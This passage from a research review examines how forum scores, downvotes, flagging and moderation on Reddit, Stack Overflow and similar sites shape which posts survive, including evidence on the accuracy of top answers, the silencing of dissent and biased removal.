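Stoddard's method needs a reasonable number of votes, so it leaves out posts that fail immediately. During the study, users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

Many overlooked posts are not bad. Gilbert found that 52% of popular links on one image subreddit, r/pics, were ignored when first posted. He told Nieman Lab that the idea came from students who had shared links without success, then watched them rise when someone else posted them. The figure covers only links that eventually succeeded, so it leaves out good links that failed once and that nobody posted again. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, found that most posts across Reddit as a whole get almost no attention.

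Better titles might explain some of the later successes. Most resubmitted links had new titles, but these usually kept most of the original words, so Gilbert thought any effect must be subtle. The small number of people who look at new posts may also matter. Only 12.9% of the GuessTheKarma players who answered a questionnaire said they voted in Reddit's feed of new posts. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem."

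Reposting corrects some of these failures. Stoddard examined videos that became popular on r/videos in 2012. Of those with more than a million views on YouTube, 59% had succeeded on their first submission, and the rest needed at least one more. GuessTheKarma largely excluded this kind of failure because it included only the highest-scoring copy of any image posted more than once with the same title.

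A high score is better evidence that a post is good than a low score is that it is bad. Stoddard found few mediocre articles among the most popular, but a low-scoring post may have had no readers.

### Whether correct answers score higher

Stack Overflow has three ways of marking a good answer: votes, acceptance by the asker, and bounties of reputation points that users can offer for the best answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats these as separate signals, but notes that posting early helps an answer win acceptance as well as votes. Acceptance can also influence later votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites work by Gantayat and colleagues, who found that voters favoured an accepted answer over alternatives that had scored as well or better before the acceptance.

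Security offers a clear test of whether scores match what is true, because experts can check code against known rules. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, labelled 1,429 answers containing Java code, 785 as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, but the difference was not significant in a test that compares ranks and so gives less weight to extreme values (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap in the averages.

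Acceptance and user reputation were little better than scores as guides to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Among 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure. The researchers chose code that appeared in similar form in more than one place, so their sample leans towards snippets that people copy.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that voters reward code that solves the immediate problem. The largest group of similar insecure snippets had 32 copies, all in answers about setting up encrypted connections or clearing connection errors. Askers accepted 13 of these answers. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and another six had comments pointing out the danger. Voters do seem to value warnings, however. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) examined insecure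 snippets that had ended up in Android apps, and answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one.

Answers also keep their votes after their advice goes out of date. Some recommend methods that were common at the time and only later became known to be unsafe. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that users had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers in the study. Age does not explain every case, however, since 58.4% of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when users posted them.

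The mix of errors on the site also changes. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated earlier security studies on newer data. In one replication, the number of snippets open to code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run hostile commands, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. Snippets with insecure ciphers fell from 564 to 356. The original study had found that users with high and low reputation were equally likely to post insecure code.

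Evidence about medical advice is less direct. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes Reddit's votes as a way for good advice to rise and poor advice to sink. For *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues had three dermatologists assess 300 Reddit posts asking about a skin problem, along with the highest-voted comment on each that offered a diagnosis. In 31% of cases, the comment named a condition that none of the dermatologists had suggested. The dermatologists rated the comments' accuracy 3.28 out of 5 on average.

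Some of those mismatches may not have been errors. The three dermatologists worked from users' photographs and agreed with one another on only 52.3% of the posts. They could also see the comment while making their diagnosis, which may have drawn them towards it. Because they did not grade lower-scoring comments, the study cannot show whether voters had picked out the best one. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) compared Reddit with two other sites, Mumsnet and Patient, and found that Reddit had both the most top ratings and the most bottom ratings.

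AI search now brings popular comments to people who never open the discussion. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, 10,000 questions on topics from 20 advice communities, including medical and legal ones. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal writing and direct instructions than personal experience.

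For general questions, the top-voted answers are mostly accurate but often incomplete. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to mark errors in the top answers to 698 questions from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. The answers did well on factual accuracy and relevance but left out important information and used unhelpful examples. The study had no low-scoring answers for comparison.

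Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, compared expert preferences with Reddit votes. Experts in seven fields read 65 pairs of Reddit answers, each with one highly upvoted answer and one with fewer votes. Averaged across the fields, they preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4% of the time, with results ranging from 40% in technology to 80% in history. The samples are tiny, and the 60% figure for law comes from one expert judging ten pairs. The experts were also judging overall quality, so some of their preferences depended more on clarity than on truth.

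Xu and colleagues also compared the reasons experts and paid non-experts gave for preferring one answer to another, although the two groups judged different questions. In 50 explanations from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and non-experts 20 times. The non-experts were much more likely to base their choice on whether an answer was concise or specific, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Many forum voters also lack knowledge of the subject they are voting on.

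## What downvotes do to people who disagree

Readers can downvote a comment because it is factually wrong or because they disagree with it, and they can tell whether they disagree even when they cannot check the facts. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun debates on Reddit, argues that downvotes can discourage legitimate conversation by setting off a "spiral of silence". In Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of that spiral, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look rarer, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet too.

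For votes to suppress dissent, voters must downvote comments because they disagree with them, not because the comments are bad. The downvotes must then reduce how many people read those comments. Finally, the downvoted commenters must stop posting, leave or change what they say, or other people must hold back from posting in the first place. The evidence is strongest that downvotes reduce readership. Much of the evidence on whether downvoted commenters fall silent suggests that they don't.

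Pew Research Center (2016) found that 91% of Reddit comments in the period it studied had a positive score, 5% had a negative score and 5% had a score of zero. Dissenting comments may therefore lose out mainly by getting fewer upvotes.

### Do voters punish disagreement?

In *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021) studied r/politics, the largest political subreddit, during the 2016 US election. They identified which candidate users supported from their activity in subreddits for supporters of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. On r/politics, Clinton supporters' comments had much higher scores on average, although Trump supporters outnumbered them in the sample by 27,012 to 4,206. One would expect this if people vote for what they agree with. But the study did not compare comments of equal quality, so worse writing or rudeness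 could explain part of the gap.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Efstratiou that Reddit users who deliberately engaged with opposing views received fewer upvotes from their home communities. These users wrote in less hostile language than others, so rudeness does not explain the result.

Rules seem to do little to stop people from voting by agreement. The subreddit r/unpopularopinion asks readers to upvote opinions that really are unpopular. One user complained that people instead upvote opinions they share and believe to be unpopular elsewhere. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes this as likely, partly because Reddit's mobile app and redesigned site did not show the reminder about the voting rule. This evidence comes from users' impressions rather than vote counts. A better test would show voters equally well-written comments on both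 sides of a question.

### Do downvoted comments lose their readers?

In an experiment by Glenski and Weninger, random downvotes lowered the final scores of Reddit comments. A lower score usually means a smaller audience, as *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) notes.

A smaller audience can still include many opponents. On r/politics in 2016, Trump supporters' comments had low average scores, yet 72% of Clinton supporters' replies within the sample went to Trump supporters. Some comments may still have gone unread.

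### How authors respond

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found that people wrote more after being downvoted, which is evidence that downvotes don't silence them. They used voting records from the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop, covering 42 million comments and 140 million votes.

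Authors of unpopular comments probably differ from other authors to begin with, so the researchers compared matched pairs:

1. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as a measure of quality.
2. They paired authors whose comments had almost the same predicted share but got very different votes. The two authors also had similar records of past comments and votes.
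3. They compared the quality of each author's next three comments.

The CNN data gave 35,640 pairs. Authors wrote worse comments after a bad reception, while a good reception made no consistent difference to quality. In a similar comparison of posting rates, authors posted about 30% more often after a bad reception and 20% more often after a good one. Those who got no feedback posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. Authors who had a bad reception also downvoted other people more in the following week.

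Many of the comments counted as having a "bad reception" got mostly upvotes. The researchers used the bottom quarter of comments by share of upvotes, counting only comments with at least ten votes. That quarter included comments with up to 73% upvotes on CNN and up to 96% on Breitbart.

The matching also depends on a weak model, whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real shares. The model could easily miss sarcasm or an opinion that most readers reject. A quarrel might cause someone to attract downvotes, write more and write worse. Cheng and colleagues report that quality fell about as much in other discussions as in the original one, which makes a single quarrel an unlikely explanation, but a bad mood can last through several discussions.

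In their data, voters also seem to respond to more than the words. After an author's comment was badly received on CNN, the share of upvotes on the author's later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from the text. Voters may have been reacting to the author or to the author's position, although a better model of the text might shrink the gap.

A newer study of Reddit also found that people post more after downvotes. Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments (Dolan, 2026, *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*). They compared users who lost the same amount of karma but differed in how noticeable the loss was. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100. This comparison helps to separate the effect of noticing downvotes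 from the habits of people who attract them.

Users whose loss was more noticeable were more likely to post again, and tended to keep posting more until their karma recovered. They stayed in the communities that had downvoted them and also tried new ones. The researchers also found that users whose strongly worded comments scored below zero tended to write more mildly the next time they mentioned the same topic.

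This last result covers only users who raised the topic again, so it leaves out anyone who dropped it. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* says that the researchers do not know whether their findings extend to more emotional subjects such as politics and religion. Milder wording could also mean that users disagreed more politely or that they disagreed less.

On Stack Overflow, downvotes drive some people away. Yang (2020), in *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation*, used a policy change that let users downvote questions without losing reputation to study the effect of downvotes. People whose questions were downvoted became less likely to ask or answer again, but those who did wrote longer posts. The result may differ from Reddit's because someone defending an opinion has a reason to return and argue, while a programmer with a problem can look for help elsewhere.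 Downvotes on programming questions also rarely express political or moral disagreement, so Yang's result is weak evidence of how downvotes affect dissenters.

A lack of upvotes may discourage dissenters more than downvotes do. *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions*, by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private subreddits, where they discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. People whose comments got more upvotes than downvotes later participated more, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*. The researchers did not assign the votes at random, so popular commenters may already have been more eager to participate. In a study on Stack Overflow, Wachs and colleagues gave upvotes at random and found that one upvote made the recipient more likely to write again. If dissenters get fewer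 upvotes, they get less of this encouragement.

### What people decide not to write

Comments that nobody posts have no score, so researchers have to ask people about them. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed active members of political subreddits about eleven disputed topics, including abortion and military spending. For each topic, members chose which of two opposing views they agreed with and estimated whether most of the subreddit shared it. They then rated how likely they would be to post that view if nobody else had. The researchers left out views that members thought the subreddit should not allow. The final sample had 439 answers from 58 people in 12 subreddits.

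People who thought they were in the minority were likely to post their view in 27.9% of cases, compared with about half for people who thought the majority agreed with them. Much of the minority's silence is therefore ordinary reluctance to post. Perceiving themselves as the minority lowered people's likelihood of posting by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, after accounting for personality, posting habits and strength of opinion.

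Supporters of minority views may also withhold their votes. Members said they would probably upvote 65.4% of comments expressing a minority view they shared, compared with 83.0% for majority views. The difference was not quite statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors (p = 0.07).

If 30% of a subreddit's members held a minority view and posted it 27.9% of the time, while the rest posted theirs half the time, the minority would write about 19% of the comments. Readers who judged opinion by the comments would underestimate the minority's size, and some of its members might then stop posting their view.

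The survey records intentions, which may differ from behaviour, and it does not show that downvotes cause the silence. People may also stay silent because they fear personal attacks or expect moderators to remove what they write. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on r/politics, where about 74.4% of the linked content leaned liberal but only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Self-silencing could explain this gap, but so could liberal members posting more.

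There is little direct evidence that newcomers adapt before they first post. Zhao and colleagues cite Duguay, who found that long-standing users of a subreddit express more uniform opinions and that new users are linked to more variety. So at least some newcomers post dissenting views. Opinions could become more uniform later because these newcomers adapt or because they leave.

### Forums without downvotes

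If downvotes silence people, removing the button should bring some of them back. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, cite two studies in which it did. In a field experiment by Matias and colleagues, hiding downvotes on political subreddits raised the share of commenters who had not commented there before. Khern-am-nuai and colleagues found that after a popular forum removed downvoting, it had more posts and replies, more varied replies and less toxic language. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an unpublished draft, found instead that people on Reddit commented less when the button was hidden.

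Tests of hiding downvotes on Reddit are weak because moderators can only hide the button by changing a page's style. Members of the forum Tildes, discussing a pilot study on r/politics, pointed out that 55% of users were on mobile devices, where the change had no effect. Some communities also want the button. *Down with Downvotes* describes four subreddits that restored it, one after only ten hours. Members of some communities had worried about losing a way to mark spam and false posts.

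Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues' study covers 155 million comments in 55 political subreddits from 2010 to 2018. Nine of the subreddits changed which votes they allowed, and the researchers compared the change in those nine with the change in the other 46 over the same period. They used a language model trained on 4,500 hand-labelled comments to detect three styles of political speech. Deliberative speech gives reasons, civic speech is looser but inclusive, and demagogic speech oversimplifies and divides people into "us" and "them".

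Discussion was more deliberative and civic in subreddits where users could upvote, with or without downvotes, and most demagogic where they could not vote at all. This is evidence against removing voting to improve debate. It does not show whether minority opinions became more common, because a comment expressing either a majority or a minority opinion can be deliberative or demagogic. Subreddits may have changed their voting because their discussions were already getting worse.

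### Who stays long enough to be counted

Most people leave a political forum quickly, whatever their views. Rizoiu and colleagues studied 871,955 posts and comments from a subreddit about Brexit, written between November 2015 and February 2021. They divided those years into 27 periods, with major political events as the boundaries. Of the users who posted, 70.5% appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% posted in three or more in a row.

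Users who commented more were more likely to return, and an increase of one standard deviation in the number of comments doubled the odds. The one-sidedness of a user's comments did not significantly predict whether they returned once the researchers controlled for activity and the number of people the user had talked to. People who stayed were more likely than active users as a whole to take a side (54% versus 42%), but their views were less strong on average.

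These results count against the idea that people with strong opinions are driven out. They do not show whether dissenters leave sooner, because the study compared users by how one-sided they were, not by which side they took, and it did not examine votes. Users who returned also contributed more to the archive, writing an average of 18.5 comments per period, compared with 3.8 for those who did not return.

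### Why two studies disagree about echo chambers

In an echo chamber, people mostly hear from others who agree with them. Rizoiu and colleagues concluded that echo chambers dominated the Brexit subreddit, because nearly 40% of interactions were between like-minded users and exchanges between opponents were rare. De Francisci Morales and colleagues found no echo chamber on r/politics. They compared 716,765 real replies with a version that randomized who replied to whom but kept the number of replies each user wrote and received.

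| Replies on r/politics, 2016 | Observed share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporter to Trump supporter | 40% | 43% |
| Trump supporter to Clinton supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
| Clinton supporter to Trump supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
| Clinton supporter to Clinton supporter | 10% | 12% |

Half of all replies were between people in opposing camps, compared with 45% expected by chance. The other half were between people on the same side, a larger share than on the Brexit subreddit. The two studies reached opposite conclusions partly because one measured the share of like-minded interactions and the other compared that share with what chance would produce.

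People on the Brexit subreddit could often reply to others who agree with them by chance alone. In a hand-labelled sample, 887 texts opposed Brexit and 225 supported it, about an 80-20 split. If people who took a side replied to one another at random in those proportions, about 68% of their exchanges would be between people who agreed (0.8² + 0.2²).

The studies also counted different people. Rizoiu and colleagues included everyone who posted, and in 58% of cases a user's comments in a given period showed no overall leaning. De Francisci Morales and colleagues included only people who wrote on r/politics and were known to support a candidate. Of the 110,806 Trump supporters they identified across Reddit, about three quarters did not write on r/politics in 2016. Opponents may therefore mix freely within a subreddit even when most of one side stays away from it. Replies between the camps were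 more negative in tone than replies within each camp.

### Where the missing dissent is

Some dissent remains in the archive with a low score. A developer who filters comments by score can recover it by lowering the threshold, but this also lets in bad comments. For Reddit posts, the share of upvotes helps separate dissent from bad content. To find topics that divided a subreddit, Zhao and colleagues took posts with at least 30 comments, dropped those with negative scores, and sampled from the quarter with the lowest share of upvotes.

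Other dissent appears only in separate communities. In *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022), Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues sorted 918 political subreddits into 16 communities by shared authors. Users posted mainly in their home community, though they also commented elsewhere. Centre-left subreddits held 56% of the 421 million comments, pro-Trump subreddits 11% and conservative ones just over 1%. Changing the score threshold for r/politics does not add comments posted only on r/The_Donald. To get those, a developer has to include that subreddit as well, where a high score reflects the approval of people who already agree.

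In the example of a 30% minority that writes 19% of the comments, suppose a score threshold keeps half of the minority's comments and 90% of everyone else's. The minority's share of the remaining text falls to about 12%. Removing the threshold brings it back to 19%, but no threshold can bring it to 30%, because the missing comments were never written.

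## Whose posts are flagged and removed

Moderators also remove some dissenting comments, and lowering a score threshold does not bring those back. Reddit's moderators removed more than 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). If all of these were spam and abuse, leaving them out of a language model's training data would do little harm. The loss matters more if moderators remove some people's posts for things they let others do.

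### What a flag can mean

Many removals start with a flag. In 2011, a Facebook user posted a picture of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Several other users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it. Critics pointed out that pictures of straight couples kissing stayed up, and the company restored the picture and apologised. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, use the case to introduce the ambiguity of flags. Facebook received the same report whether the people who flagged the picture believed that it broke a rule or disliked seeing gay men kiss.

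Crawford and Gillespie call flags "a thin form of communication". On the video service Vine, a flag was a single click with no room for a reason. YouTube offered menus of reasons and a 500-character box for explanation, but the company chose the categories. Users had no way to mark something as troubling but worth keeping. Readers who don't object to a post usually can't say so either, so the number of flags doesn't show what share of readers objected. Hacker News's "vouch" link is a partial exception, though it only helps a post that has already been hidden as "dead".

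Flagging can also be organised, with a group agreeing on a target and its members all reporting it. Where enough flags hide a post automatically, as on Hacker News, the group can succeed before a moderator looks. Where moderators check each report, the campaign still influences which posts they check. Crawford and Gillespie describe a dispute that could not be settled from the flags alone. A conservative group called Truth4Time was accused of coordinating its members to flag pro-gay groups on Facebook, but one of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were flagging its members' posts.

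It is hard to say how common such flags are. In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked for safeguards against malicious flagging. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compares the number of flags that Yahoo Answers users filed and received with the number that the site upheld. The counts were highly correlated, and the researchers concluded that users generally did not abuse flagging, although the site did not penalise mistaken reports. But a high correlation doesn't show that most flags were valid, because the correlation would have been perfect even if the site had rejected 40% of every user's flags.

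### What moderators take down

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 top subreddits over ten months. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran the removed comments through all 100 classifiers. If at least 85 predicted removal, the researchers treated the comment as a breach of a "macro norm", a rule that moderators enforce across most of Reddit (*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, 2019). They grouped these comments by topic and read examples to identify the rules. They also found norms that only certain groups of subreddits shared, and others specific to a single subreddit.

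Most of the eight macro norms concern abuse, such as racist and homophobic language, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. One covers opposing political views about Donald Trump, and another covers abuse and criticism of moderators. So some political disagreement was apparently at risk of removal across much of the site. But the comments about Trump may also have been rude, and a classifier that predicts removals cannot show whether the moderator objected to the opinion or the tone.

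*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) gives a milder picture of how moderators treat their critics. The researchers saved posts and comments as users wrote them, later checked which were gone, and found 263,657 removed items from 100 communities. The average community removed one item that mentioned the moderators for every 102 that did not, and the researchers call such removals extremely rare. But items that mention the moderators would still be more likely than others to be removed if they made up fewer than one in 103 of the items that stayed up.

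Moderators leave most rule-breaking comments alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed about one in 20 of the comments that broke macro norms in 2016, and about one in 10 in 2020. Even if every comment they removed broke a norm, they could still have been unfair in choosing which violations to remove.

### Whether moderators remove their opponents

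*Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) tested whether politics influences which comments Reddit's moderators remove, using comments from over a hundred local subreddits. *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that the study covered more than 600 million comments and that its data on removed comments came from 1.2 million users.

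The researchers estimated political leanings from what people wrote and from their network connections. On a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62, so moderators as a group were only slightly to the left of the people they moderated. But they were more likely to remove a comment if its politics were opposed to their own. This difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but with hundreds of millions of comments, even a very small difference could be significant.

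Huang told the University of Michigan that the bias "is not limited to any one side" (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*). A difference in rule-breaking alone would not explain why moderators on both sides tend to remove opponents' comments. If conservatives simply broke more rules than liberals, conservative moderators would also remove more conservative comments than liberal ones.

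People may behave worse when they visit their opponents. Efstratiou and colleagues cite earlier work that found some Reddit users had "anti-social homes", communities where they went to be hostile, and evidence that brigades harassed users in other communities. If so, moderators who judged comments only by tone would remove more comments from visiting opponents. The archive may understate this hostility, because moderators have already removed some of it. Efstratiou and colleagues noted that moderation might explain why users who mostly stayed in their home community were unusually polite in certain other communities.

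Huang and colleagues also compared matched users and found that people wrote less political speech in a subreddit after its moderators had removed their comments. This adds to the self-silencing that downvotes may cause. They then simulated what would have happened otherwise and concluded that biased removal makes echo chambers more intense.

Removals could reduce a group's share of comments more by discouraging its members from writing than by deleting what they wrote. Suppose a minority writes 30% of a subreddit's comments, and moderators remove 10% of the minority's comments and 5% of everyone else's. The minority's share of the remaining comments falls only to 28.9%. If the minority also writes a quarter fewer comments because of the removals, its share falls to 23.3%.

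People's choices about which subreddits to join can make a forum one-sided, as can moderation. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) lists biased moderation as a possible cause of site-wide echo chambers, but its authors doubt that it is the only cause of Reddit's leftward lean.

### Unequal removal and unequal rule-breaking

If moderators remove 4% of one group's posts and 2% of another's, they may be biased, or the first group may break the rules twice as often. Leaving aside posts that moderators remove by mistake, a group's removal rate is the product of three numbers:

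share removed = (share that break a rule) × (share of those that moderators notice) × (share of noticed violations that they remove)

Only the last number depends directly on how a moderator judges a post. The middle one depends largely on flags, which can work against a minority even if nobody flags dishonestly. Suppose 100 people read each post, 80 on one side of politics and 20 on the other. Readers flag only posts that really break a rule, but they overlook violations by their own side, and each opponent has a 2% chance of flagging a violation. A violation by someone in the majority has 20 possible flaggers and a 33% chance of being flagged at least once, while one by someone in the minority has 80 possible flaggers and an 80% chance. A fair moderator who acts on every flag will therefore remove the minority's violations more than twice as often.

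Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, tried to compare people who behaved alike. They studied Big Issues Debate, a political discussion group on the knitting site Ravelry, where liberals outnumber conservatives. Its moderators usually leave a rule-breaking post up and cross out the offending words, so the researchers could read what had been moderated, which few forums allow. The data covered 350,376 posts by 3,320 users over nearly ten years.

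The analysis had three steps:

1. Readers in the group can tag a post "agree" or "disagree". The researchers classed users as holding minority views if they drew more disagreement than agreement in most of their discussions. In a check on 40 posts, the tags matched two human judges' ratings of posts as liberal or conservative almost perfectly.
2. A language model sorted sentences by what they were doing, such as making a claim or reporting an experience. Three kinds were much more common in moderated posts: personal opinions, exclamations and challenges to other people's views. The researchers used these to measure how risky each post was.
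3. They estimated how the odds of moderation depended on the author's viewpoint, allowing for the post's riskiness and the author's recent record with the moderators.

The odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for users with minority views. Shen and colleagues still call the bias small and its impact negligible, because a standard measure of effect size came to 0.13. Both descriptions can be correct, since moderators intervened in few posts. If they moderated 0.5% of posts by users with majority views, an odds ratio of 5.7 would imply about 2.8% for similar posts by users with minority views. This difference hardly changes the forum as a whole, but a user with minority views who wrote 200 such posts could expect about six to be moderated instead of one.

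The study's measure of behaviour is also rough. Sarcasm can sound like an ordinary opinion, and readers may have tagged a post "disagree" because it was rude, which would make some rude users look like political dissenters. The researchers could not identify which moderator had acted, and they point out that unequal flagging could produce the same gap even if moderators were unbiased. Most of the users who complained accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that others had done the same without being punished.

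Experiments can better separate these explanations because the researchers choose the comments that people moderate. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, participants decided which comments to remove from a discussion of a political cause. Those who identified strongly with the cause removed about 30% of the comments that opposed it and 16% of those that supported it. Other participants removed about 20% of each, which suggests that the two sets of comments were about equally objectionable. Unequal flagging and rule-breaking cannot explain the difference. However, the participants were not experienced moderators and had no community to answer to.

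Studies of large platforms have found less evidence of political bias after accounting for users' behaviour. In *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two standards of fairness. "Independence" requires equal removal rates for both political sides, while "separation" requires equal rates among comments that are alike in relevant respects, such as whether they contain hate speech. When the researchers used propensity scoring to compare YouTube comments with similar measured characteristics, comments on left-leaning and right-leaning videos were equally likely to disappear. The study classified the politics of the videos, not the commenters, so it could miss bias against commenters whose politics differed from the video's.

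A *Nature* study of 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 US election found that Twitter suspended Trump supporters 4.4 times as often as Biden supporters. The Trump supporters also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites (Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*). To address possible bias in the ratings of those sites, the researchers also used ratings from panels made up only of Republicans and found the same pattern. A politically neutral rule could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, but sharing a poor source is not always against the rules, and users may have been suspended for something else.

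*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) compared Facebook news pages within the same political band. Among far-left pages, removed posts accounted for 1.02% of user engagement with sources known for misinformation and 0.57% with other sources. The share was higher for misinformation sources in all five bands. This is good evidence that unreliability is associated with removal whatever a page's politics, but it does not rule out political bias as well.

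Researchers can also check removals against a community's written rules. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) used three months of public moderation logs from 340 subreddits to study temporary accounts, which people create to post anonymously. These accounts had more of their content removed than others did, but moderators seemed to treat similar violations alike.

All these designs need the text of removed posts, which is now harder to get. Pushshift closed to the public in 2023 and reopened only to moderators, who can see data from their own communities. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) presents a tool that works around this by recording posts as they appear and checking on them later. The tool cannot recover anything moderators removed before recording began.

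### Identity, dialect and automatic filters

Groups with similarly high removal rates can also lose posts for different reasons. Haimson and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users and found that conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others. Conservatives' removed posts often contained misinformation, hate speech or other banned material. Transgender people reported that sites removed their posts as "adult" even though the posts followed the rules, and Black people often had posts about racism removed. These are users' own accounts, and people may judge their own posts kindly, but that would apply to all three groups.

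Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* reaches a similar conclusion from eight years of research. When platforms removed more posts from one political side, the gap tended to reflect a difference in behaviour. Marginalised groups, however, were more likely to have posts removed that broke no rule.

Automatic filters can also flag some groups' posts more than others'. Sap and colleagues (2019) examined tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness and that developers used to train such filters. Labellers more often marked tweets in African American English as offensive. Some words that are insults in one dialect are friendly in another, and a labeller who doesn't know the dialect may miss the difference. Models trained on the labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. Labellers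 were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so the problem lay at least partly in the labelling.

Newer filters have not solved this problem. In a 2023 study of 1.8 million Reddit comments in several languages, summarised by Baker and Kadiyala, Ye and colleagues found that filters for toxic language did poorly outside English. Moderators also left up many highly offensive comments and removed many harmless ones, so a filter trained to copy their decisions will learn their errors too.

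### What strict moderation gains

Moderators can correct for a forum's votes by removing posts. On r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where people with historical knowledge answer questions, moderators remove answers that don't meet strict standards. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023) explains that they were strict partly because readers had been upvoting hateful myths. Anyone who used the scores to judge quality would have counted those myths as good answers. Strict removal plausibly improves the answers that remain, but the moderators' reasons don't show by how much. Historians could test this directly by grading both the removed and the surviving answers without knowing which were which.

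Moderation may also make discussion more civil. Chris Vargo, who studied incivility on Reddit, credits its "self-enforcing communities" and says "they work" (CU Boulder's *Code Reddit*, 2025). Many of the people interviewed for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, who post about gun policy, also thought moderation could help opponents talk to each other, but the researchers concluded that moderators would need different tools.

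Users may also learn from removals. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu studied more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. Alsup reports that users in the study whose posts moderators had removed later broke fewer rules and got more upvotes. They improved more when moderators explained their decision. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

This result and the drop in political speech that Huang and colleagues found may partly reflect the same change, though this one sounds more encouraging. Someone who stops expressing an unpopular opinion will probably get more upvotes and fewer removals, even if their writing is no better. Distinguishing learning from conformity would require knowing whether the later posts were better argued or merely more agreeable to the subreddit.

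On the technology news site Slashdot, users whose comments are highly rated can become moderators for a time and raise or lower the ratings of other people's comments. To keep moderators in check, other users review their decisions, which is called meta-moderation. Shen and colleagues cite work by Lampe and colleagues, who argue that the system filters out unproductive behaviour and teaches newcomers the community's norms. It also spreads the work and reduces the power of a single biased moderator.

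Meta-moderation gives less protection against a bias that most users share. If 80% of users hold the same view and three randomly chosen users review each decision, people with that view will be the majority on about 90% of panels. Shen and colleagues suggest that an independent panel of judges might protect minorities better, provided the judges are aware of their own biases.

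## How scores and removals select forum text for pretraining

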